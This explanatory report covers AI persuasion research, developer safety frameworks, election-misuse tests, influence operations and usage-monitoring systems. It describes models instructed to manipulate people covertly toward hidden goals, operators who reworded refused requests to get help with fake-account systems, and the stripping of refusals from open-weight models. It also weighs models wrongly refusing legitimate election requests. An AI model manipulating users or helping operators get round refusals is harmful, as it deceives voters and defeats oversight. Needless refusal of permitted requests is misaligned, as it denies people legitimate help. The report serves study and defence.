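The largest recent experiments by a developer are Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation, which the company treats as a harmful kind of persuasion. A manipulator gets around a person's reasoning, for example by inventing a deadline or making her feel guilty. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health supplements.

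The researchers gave one group a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. They gave a second group a model with the same kind of goal, but told it not to deceive and did not mention those tactics. A control group read cards that also leaned towards one side. Participants could then sign a petition, donate or invest part of their payment, or make a similar commitment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

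The study reports most results as odds ratios, which can make effects look larger than they are. Of the people who started on the opposite side of a policy question, 174 of 553 (31%) switched after reading the cards. Among those who talked to a model given no manipulative instructions, 232 of 508 (46%) switched. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not, or 0.46 for the cards and 0.84 for the model. The odds ratio is 1.83, but the share of people who switched was only about 1.5 times as high with the model as with the cards.

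The effect on behaviour was smaller. On policy questions, 39% of the people who talked to that model agreed to sign a petition for the side it had argued for, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The difference in donations was too small to rule out chance.

Results also varied by subject. In finance, either version of the model roughly tripled the odds that people would switch to the fund it favoured. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was no better than the cards at changing people's preferences and worse at strengthening them. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, and people found them unusually convincing. A developer can therefore make its model look safer, even unintentionally, by comparing it with a persuasive control.

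The use of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of how much a model changed people's minds. A grader found these tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other model. Yet both models changed opinions on policy by about the same amount, and appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change. This is a problem for developers, because counting suspicious phrases costs much less than recruiting thousands of people. The grader was also about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones.

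Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tested only Americans would have learned little about how people in India would respond.

### From the laboratory to an electorate

A rough estimate of a model's effect on an election depends on how much a conversation with the model changes voters' views, what share of voters have such a conversation, and what share of the change lasts until they vote.

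The average effect in the *Levers* study was 9.4 points. A possible starting point for exposure is the 8% of US adults who told Pew they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. If the conversation takes place a month before the vote, about 40% of the effect remains. The average opinion across the electorate then moves by 9.4 × 0.08 × 0.40, or 0.30 points.

| Scenario | Effect in points | Voters exposed | Share that lasts | Shift in points |
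|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation, one month before the vote | 9.4 | 8% | 40% | 0.30 |
| The same, ten months before | 9.4 | 8% | 14% | 0.11 |
| US candidate experiment, one month before | 3.9 | 8% | 33% | 0.10 |
| A campaign that reaches few people, one month before | 9.4 | 1% | 40% | 0.04 |
| Most persuasive AI with very wide reach, one month before | 15.9 | 40% | 40% | 2.5 |

The 40% reach in the last row matches the survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That row is close to a worst case, because looking something up is very different from arguing for nine minutes with a chatbot built to persuade.

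All these figures depend on further assumptions, and changing them moves the first row's result of 0.30:

- Everyone hears the same side. If 60% of the exposed voters hear one side and 40% the other, most of the effect cancels out and 0.06 points remain.
- The conversation adds to other campaigning. If a party uses the AI in place of professional canvassers, it gains only the difference between them, which was 5.9 points in the 2026 study. The result is then 0.19.
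- Each voter has one conversation. Repeated conversations might add to the effect, or keep it from fading.
- People respond as they do in a paid study. Those who choose to talk politics with a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade.
- The voters who have these conversations turn out at the same rate as everyone else, and don't pass the arguments on to friends.

If a shift of 0.30 points on the scale meant that 0.30% of voters switched candidates, the winning margin would change by 0.60 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points, so a shift of that size could decide a close state, though not most elections. Fewer voters would probably switch, since many people who move on the scale stay on the same side of it.

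The experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which an everyday chatbot covertly argued about basic income, gives another estimate. Opinions shifted by about one percentage point, which could have been chance. That average already includes people who never heard the argument, so estimating the shift among all voters only requires multiplying it by the share who use the chatbot. If 40% did, the shift would be about 0.4 points. Velez and colleagues also point out that ordinary survey experiments might underestimate the risk, because people are used to their own chatbot and may trust it more than an unfamiliar one.

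Exposure matters most in these estimates because it varies fortyfold in the table, while the effect varies about fourfold and the share that lasts about threefold. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about digital content in general, where reach varies far more than persuasiveness. A developer's pre-launch experiment measures only the effect, so the developer has to guess how many people will later have such conversations and who will be behind them.

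### Persuasion as a launch criterion

To use these results in a launch decision, a developer needs a threshold for unacceptable capability, a test score that indicates a model is getting close to it, and a rule for what to do when a model reaches that score. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each handled persuasion differently.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from new models, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company rated each risk from low to critical and said it would not release a model rated above "medium". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached medium on persuasion when OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

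OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

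There is a good case for this, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot, and later evidence that most changes in opinion fade makes persuasion seem less dangerous. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with the risk, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before launch.

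Critics thought OpenAI had underrated the danger. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. OpenAI's last criterion also fits elections better than the company's decision implies, because an election result stands even if voters' opinions drift back within months.

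The revision that dropped persuasion also let OpenAI release "high" risk models with adequate safeguards, so the company did not need to drop persuasion to avoid an automatic block. The timing still looks bad, because a persuasion rating one step higher would have blocked a release under the old rules. The stronger objection is that OpenAI's reasons support taking persuasion off a list of catastrophic risks, but not ending pre-launch tests for it. The company could have kept the test and published the score without setting a threshold.

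Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. A model that reaches a lower alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the full threshold, the company must write a safety case (a reasoned argument that its safeguards are sufficient) and accept the remaining risk in an internal review before releasing the model publicly.

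This gives Google a reason to run experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, whose methods it used for Gemini 3. But the framework calls the threshold exploratory and does not define "substantially" or give the score that would trigger an alert, so an outsider who read that a model had an odds ratio of 1.83 could not tell whether that was close to the threshold. The review may also consider whether competitors' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. That is sensible for a single launch, but if every company reasoned this way, they could all release more persuasive models and each call its own contribution small.

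Google also classes manipulation as misuse, which covers outsiders who exploit a model. But a developer could use its own model to persuade people by changing the system prompt, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and a threshold focused on outsiders is a weak check on that. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone has access to persuasive AI, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

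A relative criterion might be more usable. A developer could run the same experiment, with the same control, on each new model and its predecessor, and require a review if the effect rose by more than a stated amount. It could also set a minimum accuracy for the claims a model makes while arguing a case, since audiences seem unable to filter out false claims and the developer can improve accuracy before launch.

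Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The EU also lists manipulation as a systemic risk, so a company that sells in both places has reason to keep assessing it even if its own priorities change.

But Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold for manipulation that would require particular safeguards. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This is a defensible middle position while nobody knows what score on a persuasion test should count as dangerous. The drawback is that a worrying result would not trigger any of the policy's required safeguards, and Anthropic would have to decide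 how to respond with a launch date approaching.

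## Testing and monitoring for election interference

An election sets a deadline for a company's safeguards, whatever its general policy on persuasion. For the US midterms of 3 November 2026, developers began publishing tests and plans in the spring and changed their products through the autumn. Reviews were still appearing a month after the vote.

### Anthropic's tests before the midterms

Anthropic has run what it calls policy vulnerability testing since 2023. Its post *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) describes this as red-teaming aimed at the company's usage policy. Testers ask about candidates, issues and election administration, and look for false or biased answers. They also ask for things the policy forbids, such as voter suppression tactics, to see whether the model helps. Anthropic also had automated tests, including one of how often the model refused harmful election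 requests, but the post gives no scores.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores from a test that used 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

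These scores cover all 600 prompts together. If Sonnet answered each prompt once, 99.8% means a single mistake, and Anthropic did not say whether Sonnet helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one. Legitimate requests are far more common. In a sample of 250,000 conversations that Anthropic analysed in the autumn, about 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. That is a ratio of roughly 250 to one, though it is very approximate because the second figure amounts to only about five conversations. At that ratio, a model with a 1% error rate on both kinds of request would refuse about 250 legitimate requests for every harmful one it helped with. Helping with one harmful request can do far more harm than refusing one legitimate request, so a developer needs to know both error rates.

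The definition of a legitimate request has also changed. In 2024 Anthropic banned all use of Claude for political campaigning. By 2026 it counted writing campaign content as legitimate and banned deceptive campaigns. A refusal that was correct in 2024 could therefore count as a mistake in 2026.

### What a perfect score can show

Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on 300 harmful prompts, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose it wrongly helps with a share *p* of harmful requests. The chance that it gets through 300 independent requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

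(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A model that failed on one harmful request in 100 would still get a perfect score on this test about one time in 20. If Sonnet's one mistake was on a harmful prompt, its limit is about 1.6%. When a model makes no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of harmful prompts gives nearly the exact limit, so Anthropic would need about 3,000 such prompts without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%.

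Even if a model's safeguards fail only 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past them at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive, which they are not. Anthropic based them on real conversations, but people who want to misuse a model can reword a request after a refusal or try something the testers didn't think of. The 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and the failure rate in real use could be much higher.

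Similar prompts weaken the result further. If the 300 prompts expressed only 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways, and the model treated every version of an idea alike, the test would contain 30 independent trials and the limit would be about 10%.

### Simulated campaigns and web searches

Anthropic's second test came closer to real misuse by simulating multi-turn conversations in which a propagandist worked through an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time, so both models failed far more often than on single prompts. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that these results are for models without the system prompt and monitoring that Anthropic adds after launch. Anthropic did not say how many conversations it ran. If it ran 100 per model, chance alone could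 easily explain the gap between 94% and 90%.

Before launching Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then repeated the test without safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that even these two would need substantial human direction. The result without safeguards is more useful for judging future risk because it indicates what people could do with an equally capable model if they removed its safeguards.

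Anthropic also tested whether the models looked up current information, using more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three versions. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. To answer correctly, a model must also find the right page and report it accurately.

Anthropic had released newer models by October, so the April scores are for predecessors of the models that many voters used.

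### Safeguards during the campaign

By October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all using voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles registration deadlines, polling places and voting rules. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and Google's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) also describe live vote counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic first used a banner that sent people to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that it then added official voting information and live results to Claude.

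The table compares the six companies. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and xAI come from Bernard's survey and are correct as of 10 June 2026.

| Company | Voting information and results | AI-generated images | Campaign messages and political ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data and live counts in ChatGPT | Watermark and origin data; cartoon style for scenes of election interference | Bans mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure; runs no political ads |
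| Anthropic | Banner, then Democracy Works data and live results in Claude | Claude does not generate images | Bans deceptive campaigns; allows ordinary campaign content |
| Google | Official data and live counts in Search and Gemini | Watermark and origin data; limits on misleading election images | Accepts election ads from verified advertisers, who must disclose altered content |
| Meta | No plan published for Meta AI | Uses origin data to identify AI content on its platforms | Labels AI-generated ads; Llama's terms ban disinformation |
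| Microsoft | No update since the 2024 cycle | No update since the 2024 cycle | No update since the 2024 cycle |
| xAI | No clear election policy | No clear election policy | No clear election policy |

Anthropic appears to be the only one of the six developers that has published scores for how its models respond to election misuse. OpenAI pointed to its test of political bias, which doesn't measure this, and Google described policies and tools without test results. Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

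The companies' approach to voting information has changed since 2024, when they mostly referred users to other websites. OpenAI (2024) reports that in the month before that year's US election, about a million ChatGPT responses directed users to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Anthropic sent users to TurboVote because it thought Claude was too likely to make up an answer. Putting the data directly into the chatbot helps voters who wouldn't have followed a link. But the model can still misstate what it retrieves, and a mistake by Democracy Works could now appear in three companies' products at once.

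The image marks come in two kinds. SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, can survive a screenshot. C2PA is a standard for attaching a record of an image's origin to the file. OpenAI also offers a public tool that detects these marks on images made with its own products. Bernard notes that a determined person can strip the marks, so an unmarked image may still be fake.

OpenAI's other measure was to have ChatGPT draw some scenes as cartoons. If someone asks for a picture of huge queues at a polling station, for example, it produces an illustration that people are unlikely to mistake for a photograph. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI also opened an Election Operations Center, which brought its teams together to respond quickly to misuse and was due to stay open until officials had counted all the votes.

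The Brennan Center, an outside policy institute, tested whether such safeguards worked by questioning popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including some they had made themselves. Further tests in October found that significant flaws remained. Watermarks like SynthID should help identify AI-generated content, but only if companies can read one another's watermarks.

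Political campaigns have used AI despite company rules. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated political ads by October 2026, worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Its figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000. The project thinks its 2026 total is too low because AI is hard to detect in a finished ad. The total shows how common the technique has become but provides little evidence about whether the ads deceived anyone. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) describes campaigns that use chatbots to talk to voters and warns that the chatbots may make promises the campaign does not endorse. OpenAI forbids mass messaging of this kind, but a campaign can choose another company's model.

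### What chatbots told voters

In tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, chatbots and AI search summaries were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time on questions such as when, where and how to vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger project that collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 closely fought races. The project found large differences between products and between English and Spanish, as de la Fuente and colleagues did. Companies that test mainly in English are likely to overestimate how well they serve Spanish speakers.

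Almost all such tests use fresh accounts or a developer's API, so they don't show how a chatbot's memory of its user affects its answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days of voting, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI graders rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale, with no indication of which answers had used memory.

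ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so their slant would vary somewhat even if memory had no effect. The researchers measured this variation by comparing answers given under the same setting, then subtracted it from the difference between answers with memory on and off. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's party.

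That is a tiny change in any one answer, the sample was small, and the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. But most developers' published bias tests would miss the effect, because their test prompts come without any history. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote were outright endorsements, and both came with memory on. One went to a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy. ChatGPT had given the same person a neutral answer with memory off.

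In a review published a month after the vote, Anthropic reports that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Requests for help comparing the options or picking one were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for other contests. Voters tend to know less about judicial races and ballot measures, so a chatbot's answer may have more influence. A test that concentrates on well-known races could therefore miss the questions where slant or error would do the most damage.

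Advice is also hard to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop a Republican from reaching the second round of the mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent rather than a rival Democrat. The reply differs from an unprompted endorsement because she had chosen the goal and asked for a strategy, but it still named a candidate.

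Campaign professionals have noticed that voters consult chatbots. Xinhua reports that groups on the left and right now track models' answers about candidates, and that one group recommends ways to change them. Because models search the web, pages published during a campaign can change their answers even when the models themselves stay the same, and a pre-launch evaluation cannot cover pages published later.

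### How investigators find an influence operation

A model developer may see an influence operation while someone is still choosing targets and writing the material, earlier than a social media company, which usually notices it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains how the company investigated nine operations.

An investigation starts when classifiers flag suspicious requests or someone outside the company sends a tip. Anthropic found most of the nine operations itself. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian military company, alerted it to one in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about another in Kenya after seeing a banned user return to OpenAI's platform.

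Investigators then look for connections. One account belonged to a French digital advertising agency that ran about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X. The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting, and their web addresses were registered within a ten-week period. One day in September 2025, they published nearly identical articles about a conflict within three minutes of each other.

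Technical links like these are good evidence that one operator ran the sites, but much weaker evidence of who paid. The sites took different political sides in different countries, which suggested a firm working for several clients, but Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. It could more easily tell who the users of three Iranian accounts worked for. They hid their location because Claude is not available in Iran, but repeatedly named their employers in conversation.

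Investigators search public websites and social media for the model's text to learn what happened to it. Anthropic found that one post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, exactly matched Claude's output. The company then bans the accounts that generated the material, trains its detection systems on the patterns it found and shares identifying details with other companies.

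### The operations in the threat reports

Three of the nine cases involved national elections. In one, an Istanbul technology company offered paid access to a system that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and ran about a thousand fake accounts. Claude refused some of the requests involved in building it, but the operator reworded them and carried on. Anthropic's simulated conversations were meant to find this weakness, since a model can turn down several requests and still help with much of a project.

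In Kenya, one person produced posts in batches of 50, made to look like the views of ordinary citizens. The posts praised a government minister and attacked the opposition ahead of the 2027 election. The same person used the same method to advertise shops.

The third case was in Moldova, where a former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude to spread false claims about the president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. A developer has a chance to intervene early in such operations because it can see the content being written. However, Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so in this case the company acted at least two months after the vote.

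OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024. In June 2026 it described two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that tried to influence American debate about technology policy. One blamed new data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the users had ChatGPT help with code and polish their work reports, which revealed some of their methods. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a group of Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

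In October OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 false stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed quotes a Clemson University researcher who said legitimate outlets had published some of the stories. A fake reporter whose work is published can benefit from the outlet's existing readership and reputation, which a new social media account would take much longer to build.

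### Judging reach

Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category system used by researchers in the field. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread. Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in Category One. It put the French agency's sites, the Malaysian system, and a network run by an exiled Iranian opposition group in Category Two, and three other operations in Category Three.

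The highest rating Anthropic gave was Category Four, for the operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast every day on a local radio station. Anthropic did not rate the accounts that wrote for Russian state media, but some of their material also went on air. Operators who already had an audience reached people, while most who tried to build one did not, which fits OpenAI's earlier finding that engagement depends largely on an account's existing popularity.

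The categories describe how far content spread, which is only loosely related to how many people saw or believed it. Anthropic placed a Bangladeshi fake news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on three platforms, yet it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles but was still rated Category Two. View counts are also unreliable because operators can fake them. For example, the Malaysian system included a request for a million artificial views of the prime minister's account.

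Anthropic chose the nine cases because they were the most notable and novel misuse it had found, not as a random sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how often influence operations succeed. They also exclude any operations good enough to escape detection.

### Evidence from the 2024 election

Three days after the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that influence operations related to the election had used its models to attract viral engagement or build lasting audiences. It also estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests in the previous month for images of five leading politicians.

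Neither statement covers AI's effect on the election as a whole. The first covers only the operations OpenAI knew of that used its models, and OpenAI did not define "viral". The second counts refused requests, many of which may have been jokes, and leaves out images people made with other tools.

Other evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had expected deepfakes to flood the "first AI election", and US intelligence officials had reported that foreign operations were already experimenting with AI. Meta, which could see what spread on Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election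 deepfakes from 2024 and judged that half were not intended to deceive.

Meta's figure leaves out anything its fact-checkers never saw, and a collection of known deepfakes has the same problem. But the three kinds of evidence miss different things, so a large, successful wave of AI propaganda would probably have shown up in at least one of them. They are less useful for ruling out small or local effects. In January 2024, for example, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. OpenAI's records would not have contained a call made with another company's voice software.

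### Evidence since the 2026 midterms

Of the six companies, only Anthropic appears to have published a review of the 2026 vote by early December. The company says more people used Claude than in any previous US election, and that misuse "remained rare". On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in its autumn sample.

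The claim about misuse is plausible because so few conversations in that sample broke the rules. But a share of conversations is a poor measure of harm. The Malaysian system could have made up a tiny fraction of Claude's traffic while running a thousand fake accounts. Developers would give the public a better idea of the danger if they also reported how many operations they found, how long each ran before it was banned, and how far its content spread.

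Independent assessments published since the vote deal mainly with chatbots' answers and campaigns' use of AI. Bode and Groome's review covers research presented shortly before the election, and the Princeton audit shows what some users saw in the election's last days. Neither estimates an effect on turnout or results. Researchers will need time to match survey data with voting records, and even then they will have no comparison group.

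Election officials told researchers they worried most about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and public trust. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst quoted by Bode and Groome, described a sizeable communication gap between officials and AI companies. OpenAI says it has been working with the national associations of state election officials to brief them on AI and cyber defence. County clerks may still not know which company to contact about a false polling-place notice.

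### What developers cannot see

Anthropic says it can't directly observe an influence operation once it goes live, and then depends on public posts, other companies' data and outside investigators. Private messages are harder still to trace. If a false claim moves from a website to family group chats, neither the developer nor researchers searching for matching text are likely to find it.

Operators also divide their work among tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. In the Bangladeshi operation, Claude wrote at least 1,500 image descriptions. Claude could not generate images, so the user probably gave the descriptions to another company's model. Each developer would then have seen only part of the work, and one of those parts might have looked harmless.

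Sharing information helps with this, as the tip about Kenya did. Governments can contribute intelligence that no company has, but *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms. Fewer warnings would leave companies more dependent on their own classifiers and could reduce the number of operations they report, even if interference had not declined.

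Developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's terms for Llama forbid disinformation, but when someone runs a copy on their own computer, Meta has no conversation logs to review and no account to ban. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Because the developer can act only before release, tests without safeguards matter more than refusal rates. If an open-weight model could complete most of Anthropic's autonomous campaign tasks, its developer would have to decide whether to release the weights, knowing it could not monitor for misuse or withdraw them afterwards.

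## Analysing real conversations after launch

When people use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record their conversations. These records are the most direct evidence of what people do with the model, but they include private details about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and there are too many for staff to read. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore built usage analysis systems, in which a model reads a sample of conversations and researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) introduced Anthropic's system, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

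### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a school secretary called Dana, in Springfield, Ohio, asks Claude to help her write to the county commissioners, who plan to close her local library. She gives her name, mentions that she takes her grandson there on Saturdays, and asks Claude to make the letter sound less angry. Anthropic Insights would process her conversation like this:

1. **Sampling.** Researchers draw a random sample, often of several hundred thousand conversations, and Dana's happens to be in it.
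2. **Asking questions.** A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. When asked what the user wants, it might answer "write a letter to local officials opposing the closure of a public library". Its instructions tell it to omit personal details, so Dana's name, town and grandson should disappear at this step.
3. **Grouping.** Software converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups. Dana's lands near a letter about a cancelled bus route.
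4. **Dropping small groups.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If only a handful of people had asked for letters like Dana's, the group would not appear in the results.
5. **Describing.** Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary. Dana's group might become "Write letters to local government about public services".
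6. **Auditing.** A model scores each description from 1, which means it could identify one person or a very small group, to 5, which means it identifies nobody. The system removes descriptions that reveal private information.

Claude also arranges the groups under broader headings, so a researcher can start with "civic and legal writing" and work down to Dana's group. The researcher can see how large the group is and whether it is more common in a particular language, such as Spanish, but can't tell from the data whether Dana sent the letter or whether the library stayed open. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining the tool with surveys and studies of real-world impact.

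How researchers draw the sample also affects the results. In some studies, Anthropic samples conversations directly, so each has the same chance of selection. In others, it samples Claude's replies and looks up the conversations they came from. A conversation with 20 replies is then about 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply, which makes long coding sessions look more common than quick questions.

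### Cost and accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Of this, $45 paid for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, to read the conversations and answer the questions. A person who spent two minutes on each conversation would need more than 3,000 hours.

To test the system's accuracy, the researchers needed conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. The system placed 94% of these under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of conversations, which covered 18 harmful topics such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to discuss these topics,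 which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped.

The 94% comes from a fairly easy version of the task. The system formed its own small groups, but the researchers then gave it the 20 correct headings to sort them under. When it had to write its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Conversations that Claude generates on request are also probably tidier than real ones, in which people change the subject.

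Anthropic's staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which the company's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations where the summary left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 group assignments, about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there. These results are good enough for a study of what people talk about.

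### Finding abuse and unexpected uses

When Anthropic uses the system to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. If Dana's conversation were part of a suspicious group, one of those staff members could read it.

This has helped Anthropic find abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, the system found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Another group of accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third case, people were reselling access to Claude. Because the system groups conversations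 by meaning, it can find coordinated requests even when their wording varies too much for a search for matching text to find them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, when they expected surprises. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its staff had red-teamed the feature but knew they could not predict every use, so they analysed a large sample of conversations that involved it. They used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts. Their paper gives no example of a use that surprised them, so it is hard to judge how much the analysis added to the red-teaming.

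Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic picked out conversations about American politics and voting and sorted them into groups. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Staff looked more closely at the suspicious groups and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work like writing materials. Much of that work would probably not count as misuse under Anthropic's looser 2026 rules.

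Researchers have also used the system to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain a lot of personal information. They had also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, a case that a developer would be unlikely to think of testing before launch. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

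Grouping is much less useful for finding rare misuse. One person planning an attack may not resemble enough other users to form a group, so Anthropic cannot conclude that a kind of misuse is absent just because no group matches it.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

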